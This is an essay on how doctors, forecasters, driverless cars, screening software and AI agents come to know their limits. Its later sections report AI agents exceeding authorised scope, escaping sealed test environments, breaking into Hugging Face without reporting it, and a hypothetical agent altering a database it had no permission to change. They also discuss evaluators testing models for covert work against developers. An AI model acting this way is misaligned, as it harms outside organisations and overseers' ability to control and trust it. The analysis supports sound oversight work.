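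A study of diagnosis gives less support to self-monitoring. In 2013, Ashley Meyer and colleagues gave 118 American internists four written cases, two easier and two harder. The doctors got about 55% of the easier diagnoses right and 6% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. That drop was far too small for a doctor to recognise from her own confidence that she was almost certainly wrong.

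### When trainees call a senior

Even a trainee who notices a limit may keep quiet about it. *Preserving professional credibility* (Kennedy, Regehr and colleagues, 2009) examines how medical trainees in three urban Canadian teaching hospitals decide whether to ask a supervisor for help. The researchers used grounded theory, a method that builds an explanation from what researchers see and hear instead of testing one they began with. They observed teams in internal and emergency medicine for 216 hours and interviewed them briefly afterwards. They then held 36 longer interviews, using filmed scenes to draw out considerations that people might not otherwise mention.

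When deciding whether to ask a supervisor, the trainees considered how important the clinical question was, whether it lay outside their scope of practice, and whether the supervisor was available and approachable. They also weighed their wish for independence and the fact that the supervisor would be evaluating them. They believed that asking too often, or about the wrong things, would damage their credibility, so they prepared a case for why a question was important, worked out a plan before calling, chose whom to ask, and saved some questions for a better time.

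Some of these habits also help patients, since making a plan forces the trainee to think. Saving questions is riskier, because although a question about a discharge letter can wait, delay could be disastrous if a patient's blood pressure is falling. In a second article, *'It's a Cultural Expectation...'* (2009), Kennedy and colleagues describe trainees as reluctant to ask for help unless they believe it is absolutely necessary. The interviews explain why a doctor who knows she is in difficulty might not call for help, but they can't show how many necessary calls this reluctance prevents.

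According to *Supervised workplace learning in postgraduate training*, a 2018 review, trainees ask for help more readily when the supervisor is approachable and has said clearly when to call, and less readily when the supervisor is intolerant, mentions being busy or complains about earlier calls. Supervisors may have this effect only when it isn't obvious whether to call, but those are the cases in which trainees most need to know their limits.

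The patient may also be listening when a trainee asks a supervisor for help. *Configurations for obtaining in-consultation assistance from supervisors in general practice training*, a 2020 survey, recommends teaching trainees and supervisors to consult each other in ways that improve, rather than lower, the patient's impression of the trainee's competence.

Keeping quiet also distorts what a trainee learns from experience. Suppose she handles 20 doubtful cases alone and chooses the wrong treatment in 8, but 5 of those 8 patients get better anyway. She sees 17 recoveries and concludes that she was right 85% of the time, when the true figure is 60%. Her consultant, who has had no calls, concludes that she is coping well. Neither of them learns where her competence ends, though their relationship was supposed to teach her that.

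Trainees judge their supervisors too. *With a grain of salt?* (Sturman, Jorm and Parker, 2020) lists a supervisor's credibility among the influences on whether Australian general practice trainees ask for help during a consultation. *Feedback and the educational alliance* (Telio, Regehr and Ajjawi, 2016) describes learners similarly judging feedback and the person giving it. Judging a supervisor is sensible up to a point, because a mistaken correction would leave the trainee with a worse idea of her limits. But she may also dismiss a correct one because she dislikes the supervisor.

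### How a hospital sets limits for one trainee

Hospitals use graded supervision rather than relying on trainees to find their own limits. A junior doctor learning to insert a chest drain, a tube that releases air trapped around a collapsed lung, does more of the work herself as her supervisors oversee her less closely. In 2005, the Dutch medical educator Olle ten Cate proposed organising training around tasks like this one, which supervisors entrust to a trainee once she is ready, and a five-level scale grew out of his proposal.

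| Level | What she may do | What the supervisor does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watch | Inserts the drain |
| 2 | Insert it under direct supervision | Stays in the room |
| 3 | Insert it under indirect supervision | Stays close enough to come quickly |
| 4 | Insert it unsupervised | Is not needed for the procedure |
| 5 | Supervise other trainees | Is no longer her supervisor for this task |

At level 2, her supervisor can warn her before she cuts too low, and she can compare his warning with how sure she felt. Graded supervision therefore develops her awareness of her limits, provided the supervisor explains the correction. If he takes over without explaining, she learns only that something was wrong.

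Before she moves from one level to the next, her supervisors must make an entrustment decision. They have to predict how she will manage with less help, so they consider whether she recognises her limits and is honest about them, as well as how skilfully she inserts drains. Their decision partly replaces her own judgement, since she can't declare herself ready, but it can also inform that judgement if they explain their reasons. It also gives her a motive to ask for help at the right time, because a well-judged call is evidence that she can work alone safely. The trainees in Kennedy and colleagues' study feared that calling would reduce their independence. A call can have either effect, depending on what it is about and who answers it.

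A trainee doctor's scope of practice is the list of things her role permits her to do. It might forbid doctors at her stage to insert drains in children. To comply, she only has to recognise that a patient is a child, however confident she feels. The rule almost completely replaces her own awareness of her limits, which is why it works on overconfident people. Somebody has set this limit on her authority roughly where competence usually ends, so it will be too strict for some trainees and too generous for others.

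Second opinions can be automatic or requested. If the hospital has a radiologist check the X-ray after every drain, he can catch a misplaced tube even when the clinician who inserted it had no doubts. If she has to request the check, it depends on her having doubts. Either way, she doesn't learn much unless she hears that the radiologist disagreed, and her shift may have ended by then.

Finally, the department may hold case reviews, in which doctors discuss treatment that went wrong. These reviews do the most to reduce unawareness, because she can learn from a colleague's case about a danger that had never occurred to her. But if the department reviews only disasters, she will never hear about the drains she placed badly without causing harm. Reviews also depend on people's willingness to expose their mistakes. *Tensions in Informed Self-Assessment* (2011) describes a conflict between wanting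 feedback and being reluctant to collect and use it, and reports such tensions in practising doctors as well as learners.

### Weather forecasters and the rain

Some professionals judge their own accuracy very well. In 1977, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler published a study of American weather forecasters, who had been giving the public probabilities of rain since the 1960s. The forecasters were almost perfectly calibrated. When they gave a 30% chance of rain, it rained about 30% of the time, and the match was about as close at higher and lower probabilities.

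In a 1981 study, Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead found that doctors examining patients with coughs greatly overestimated the chance of pneumonia. Among patients to whom the doctors gave a chance of nearly 90%, fewer than one in five had it. The doctors may have stated high probabilities partly because missing pneumonia is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray.

Forecasters have several advantages over doctors. They find out within a day or so whether it rained, and a rain gauge reading is hard to dispute. They also state a number every time, so anyone can check it. Doctors often never learn the outcome. Fraundorf and colleagues point out that a misdiagnosed patient may recover anyway, go to another hospital or die, and in each case the doctor may not learn of the mistake.

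The number of outcomes also matters. Suppose a doctor feels 70% sure in ten cases and later learns that she was right in five. This tells her very little, because someone who is right 70% of the time would get five or fewer out of ten about 15% of the time. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on 200 days and it rains on only 100 of them, bad luck is no longer a plausible explanation. He can make 200 such forecasts in a few years, but the doctor might not see 200 comparable patients, with known outcomes, in her whole career.

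Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein reached a similar conclusion in a 2009 article on when to trust experts' intuition. Kahneman was known for studying errors of judgement, and Klein for studying people such as firefighters who make good decisions quickly. They agreed that intuition can be trusted only if the environment is regular enough for some cues to predict what will happen and the expert has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. They warned that an expert's confidence is not a reliable sign that these conditions hold.

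Quick feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein mention an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed to have a gift for spotting patients who were about to develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them. Every new case seemed to confirm his skill. He needed a comparison with patients he hadn't touched, which more experience of the same kind would never have given him.

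People need both conditions to develop a skill, but they can discover that they lack one without both being met. Kahneman and Klein say the environment for picking individual stocks is too irregular for anyone to develop good intuition. But a stock picker who says he is 80% sure and is right half the time could still discover the discrepancy from his records. Kahneman later described reviewing eight years of results at a firm of financial advisers. An adviser's rank in one year barely predicted his rank in another, with an average correlation of 0.01, so the firm had been paying bonuses for luck. He told the executives, and as far as he could tell, the firm carried on as before.

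### Does the feedback have to come from people?

The financial advisers had colleagues, managers and clients who held them to account, as doctors do, but none of this showed them that their rankings were due to luck. The forecasters also worked among colleagues, but they could check their forecasts against whether it rained. This suggests that professionals learn their limits mostly from feedback about outcomes, and that social relations help largely because they supply it. The comparison isn't controlled, since forecasting rain differs from picking stocks in many ways. But if this explanation is right, a program that received the same feedback could learn from it too.

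A good objection to using forecasters as an example of learning without other people is that the weather service required them to state probabilities, then stored and scored their forecasts. Without that arrangement, a forecaster might have remembered his successes and forgotten the rest, as most people do. He learned from the weather, but an institution made him compare his forecasts with it. Someone working alone could keep the same records, though few people do so for long unless they have to.

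A forecasting tournament provides better evidence because the researchers assigned people at random. Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and colleagues reported in 2014 that volunteers who predicted political events in teams were more accurate than those who worked alone, although both received scores once the outcomes were known. A short lesson in probability also improved accuracy. The team result shows that other people can add something to outcome feedback. But teammates shared news and arguments as well as criticism, and accuracy depends on knowledge of the world as well as of oneself, so the experiment doesn't show that being accountable to others made the difference.

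Feedback may also correct overconfidence only partly. In the study of knee injections, a training course brought participants' confidence somewhat closer to their performance, but they remained overconfident.

In some cases, only other people can supply the feedback. If a doctor wants to know whether she frightened a patient while explaining a diagnosis, the outcome is the patient's reaction. She may misread his face, and no scan will show whether she did. Davis and colleagues describe 17 British general practitioners with extra training in the care of dying children, who reported what they needed to learn and kept diaries. The doctors identified needs in biomedical subjects but missed 8 of the 11 most important needs that researchers found in the diaries, which concerned matters such as ethics, communication and teamwork. The study is tiny, but I find it striking that someone else had to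 point out evidence in the doctors' own writing.

When a patient goes to another hospital, the doctor usually learns the outcome from other people, but a shared database could report it just as well. Similarly, a doctor can't safely learn about rare accidents from her own fatal errors. She has to learn from someone else's, but a written account may be enough.

Professionals also have to learn the limits of their authority from other people, because they can't learn them from good outcomes. The registrar who went against the consultant's plan could have seen the patient improve and still learned nothing about whose decision it was.

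## Who sets and detects the limits of AI systems in use

Makers of driverless cars write down the conditions in which the automated driving is designed to work, much as a hospital writes down what a trainee doctor may do at her stage. They call these conditions the operational design domain, which can cover places, types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. One car's domain might include every street in a particular city, by day or night, in rain but not in snow. California has required companies that offer driverless rides to state this domain and certify that their cars can't drive themselves outside it.

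A car can check many of these conditions itself. It can find its position on a map, and its sensors can detect falling snow. But the maker uses tests and driving records to decide which conditions belong on the list. The car can therefore keep to its limits perfectly without any information about why they were set.

Even inside its domain, a car can meet a situation it can't resolve, such as a police officer waving traffic onto the wrong side of the road. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that these cars generally stop and request remote help when they are uncertain. At Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in San Francisco, a "fleet response" team handles these requests, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

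### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut off power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo explains that its cars are designed to treat a junction with dark lights as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but occasionally ask a person to confirm that choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests for confirmation in a short time that a backlog built up, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited for an answer.

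The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that over 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

Each car may have behaved sensibly on its own, because asking for help causes little delay when the answer comes in seconds. Suppose 20 staff can each answer one request a minute. If 10 cars ask at once, they all have an answer within a minute, but if 600 ask at once, the last one blocks its lane for half an hour. Under the formula for when asking is worthwhile, the cars should ask less often as the wait grows, but a car can't see the queue, so somebody has to send it that information. An analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society adds that some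 of the taxis were blocking each other. Staff may have had to move particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats every car separately. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, and a car can't request help without a connection.

Koopman called the event an "operational management failure" and said it didn't look like a fault in the cars' software. That seems mostly right. The limit that mattered was how many requests the cars and the staff could handle together, and Waymo, not the city, was in the best position to know it. At a hearing in March 2026, the company's representatives declined to tell the city's supervisors how many remote operators it had for each car.

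Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when it had fewer cars. It is now sending its cars information about power cuts, which only the company had before, so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. This also means more crossings without a human check. Whether that is safe depends on how often the checks had been catching mistakes, which Waymo doesn't give in its account.

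### How many radiologists should read a scan

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every scan. The MASAI trial tested whether software could pick out the scans that need two readers. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to ordinary double reading or to screening supported by AI. The software scored each woman's scans from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, and one read the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists decided whom to call back for more tests.

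If one woman in ten scores 10, this arrangement takes 110 readings for the scans of 100 women instead of 200, or 45% fewer. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports a similar reduction of 44% in the trial's earlier results, along with 29% more cancers detected.

The danger is that the software will give a low score to a scan with a tumour in it, which one person will then read instead of two. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), which reports the latest results, addresses this by counting interval cancers, those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening or within two years. HealthDay (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or about 82 women against 93. The press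 release that ecancer reproduces calls this a 12% reduction, but a difference of 11 cancers could easily be chance. The researchers set out to show that the AI arrangement was not appreciably worse, and they did. Screening caught 80.5% of the cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and epocrates reports that it correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

The researchers chose the cutoff of 10 before the trial began, and the company that made the software had set the scale. The software only produced a score, which measures how strongly a scan suggests cancer, not how likely the software is to be wrong. A scan may score 10 because the software rates cancer as almost certain. Another may score 2 because it contains a kind of tumour the software can't detect. So the second radiologist reads the scans that seem likely to show cancer, which may not be the ones the software is likely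 to get wrong.

MASAI is therefore good evidence that a hospital can use a fallible program safely even if the program can't tell when it is failing. The evidence that the cutoff was safe came from waiting two years to see which women developed cancer, which the images could not have shown on the day of screening. The trial tested one AI system in Sweden, so a hospital with different scanners or less experienced radiologists would need to check its own results.

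### Agents that stop to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses about 500,000 sessions of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to compare how often Claude stops to ask its user a question with how often users interrupt it. New users interrupted about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%, where a turn is the work between a user's instruction and Claude's next stop. Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks, according to Anthropic's summary, which Kostov reposted in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*.

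The table gives the most common reasons on each side.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To collect diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
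| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change what they were asking for | 5% |

When Claude stopped, it rarely seemed to be reporting that a task was too hard. In the largest group of stops, Claude could apparently have continued in several ways and asked which one the user preferred, like the robot with two plastic bowls. The requests for access and approval, 23% together, concerned what Claude was allowed to do. The most revealing figure is probably the 32% of interruptions in which users supplied context or a correction. In at least some of these, Claude had missed something and kept working until the user noticed.

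Claude also asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude is somewhat calibrated about its own uncertainty. But complex tasks usually have more steps, so even an agent that asked at random points would ask somewhat more often on them. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions. Claude itself also classified the reasons for the stops. A better test would let the agent continue in a random sample of the cases where it would have stopped, and count how often the work went wrong.

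An agent's maker influences how often it asks the user questions. In a separate account, Anthropic describes training Claude by putting it in ambiguous situations and reinforcing the choice to pause instead of assuming. The company wants to avoid overdoing this, because an agent that stops at every possible question is not much use. Users also adjust with experience. New users let Claude work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and very experienced users in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupt more, so they still seem to be paying attention, and they may have learned where Claude tends to go wrong. Anthropic concludes that an agent's autonomy in practice is "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product".

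### Going beyond what is authorised

Reuters reported in September 2026, following the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, meaning the actions that the people in charge of a task have permitted.

An agent can go beyond its scope without making a technical mistake. Suppose a company asks an agent to repair one database, and the agent finds that the fault lies in another, which it has no permission to change. It changes the second database anyway, and the repair works. The agent may have been right to be 95% sure that the repair would succeed, but the odds of success don't determine whether it was allowed to make the repair. More skill can make this problem worse, because a weaker agent would have failed to change the second database.

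Engineers don't have to rely on the agent to respect such a limit, because they can withhold the password for the second database. But a barrier blocks only the routes that somebody thought of. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes how Claude models reached the internet from test environments that were supposed to be sealed off and entered the real systems of outside organisations. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test.

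OpenAI found the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra through its own tests, before the public could use the model. In the other case, Hugging Face noticed the attack on it before OpenAI did. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August 2026, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. So for several days after the disclosure, neither the agents nor OpenAI had reported the breach.

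### What makers have to write down

The European Union's AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to document the systems' limits. Under Article 13, the instructions that come with a system must include its purpose, its accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could make it dangerous. Where appropriate, they must also include how well it performs on particular groups of people. For example, the instructions for a system that reads medical scans might have to include a warning that it performs badly on children. Article 14 requires makers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limitations, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and override or stop it.

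These duties have not started yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk duties. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as screening job applicants, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as toys.

Neither article requires a system to recognise its own limits. The maker has to know them and tell users, which is close to what Weizenbaum asked of computer scientists in 1972. A maker can't document a danger that nobody has foreseen, so human oversight under Article 14 matters most for dangers left out of the Article 13 documentation. But the person overseeing the system also needs enough time to step in. Waymo's staff had the power to help every car in San Francisco but couldn't reach them all.

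Developers of language models publish system cards, which are long reports on a new model's abilities, safety tests and known weaknesses. The developer usually writes the card after most of the training is over, so the model doesn't learn the card's contents. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiments with stated success rates suggest that putting the relevant figures into the model's instructions would help.

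The timing of the tests is a more serious problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that, until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model shortly before its release. The Hugging Face attack happened much earlier in development, so those tests could not have caught it. Apollo tests AI models for a living and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the point about timing is hard to dispute.

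### Outsiders inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving this access to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo, for example, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this.

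The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI. METR's terms come from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Apollo's come from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
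|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Restrictions | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No internal Slack messages; must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with staff it hasn't pre-approved |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question | OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

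Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. The restrictions in the table support his argument. OpenAI had already told NPR, in the report carried by Boise State Public Radio, that there are no standards yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

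The restrictions on talking to staff may matter more than those on documents. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR for the same report that employees "help you find your blind spots". An evaluator can request a file only if she suspects that it exists, but an engineer can mention a strange result that she would never have asked about. He may not start that conversation if he knows that his employer will have to hear about it first.

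METR's recent work at Anthropic shows that outside reviewers can judge a model's abilities differently from its developer, even with access to much of the same evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for automating AI research. This matters because a developer has to know when a model can do more than expected, as well as when it can do less. The disagreement doesn't prove METR right, but without an outside review the public would have had only Anthropic's interpretation.

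The public still can't check who is right. METR's companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the details could show other developers how to go faster (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He also said METR's assessment was separate from the embedded evaluators, so it isn't a test of the new terms. Those terms are at least better than some earlier ones. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the same report for METR, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Anthropic could have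 vetoed the whole review, though it removed nothing.

All of this is voluntary, and the companies choose their own evaluators. Anthropic is also paying the consulting firm Accenture for evaluations, although the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued against such ties. A company learns less from passing an evaluation when it chose the evaluator and is also its business partner.

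### Finding a limit or making up for a lack

One could say that a system's limits become known only through all these people and documents. Apollo Research argues along these lines that how a company runs and monitors a model can affect the risk as much as the model's own characteristics. Or one could say that these people and documents make up for something the system lacks, and that a car or an agent that really knew its limits would need much less supervision.

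One way to choose between these views is to ask what would happen if the system had all the information its supervisors have. A Waymo car that receives news of a power cut needs less help at a dark junction, so human confirmation was partly making up for information the car lacked. The same is probably true of many of the corrections users gave Claude Code. As agents get better at noticing what they have missed, users should need to interrupt less often to supply missing information.

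The first view does better with the backlog in San Francisco, because finding that limit didn't require a community of people. A central program that tracked every car and every operator could have predicted how long 1,500 cars would wait for an answer. Engineers could not have learned this by testing one car, even for years, because the wait depended on the size of the fleet and the number of staff.

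The MASAI cutoff is an intermediate case. Somebody had to follow the women for two years, but a program with access to their later diagnoses could have done the counting. The program could not have decided how many missed cancers would be acceptable in return for 44% less reading. Similarly, an agent with full information could identify the scope its user has permitted, but the user still has to decide what to permit.

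Supervision alone doesn't show that a system lacks self-knowledge. Airlines regularly test experienced pilots, and this doesn't mean the pilots are unaware of their own abilities. A better comparison is how people and programs respond to correction. A doctor who hears that she misread an X-ray can be more careful with the next one that same night, while a program whose settings are locked by its maker will repeat the mistake until the maker changes them. But when Waymo learned from the power cut, it could apply the lesson to every car in its fleet, whereas a hospital has to teach its doctors one at a time.
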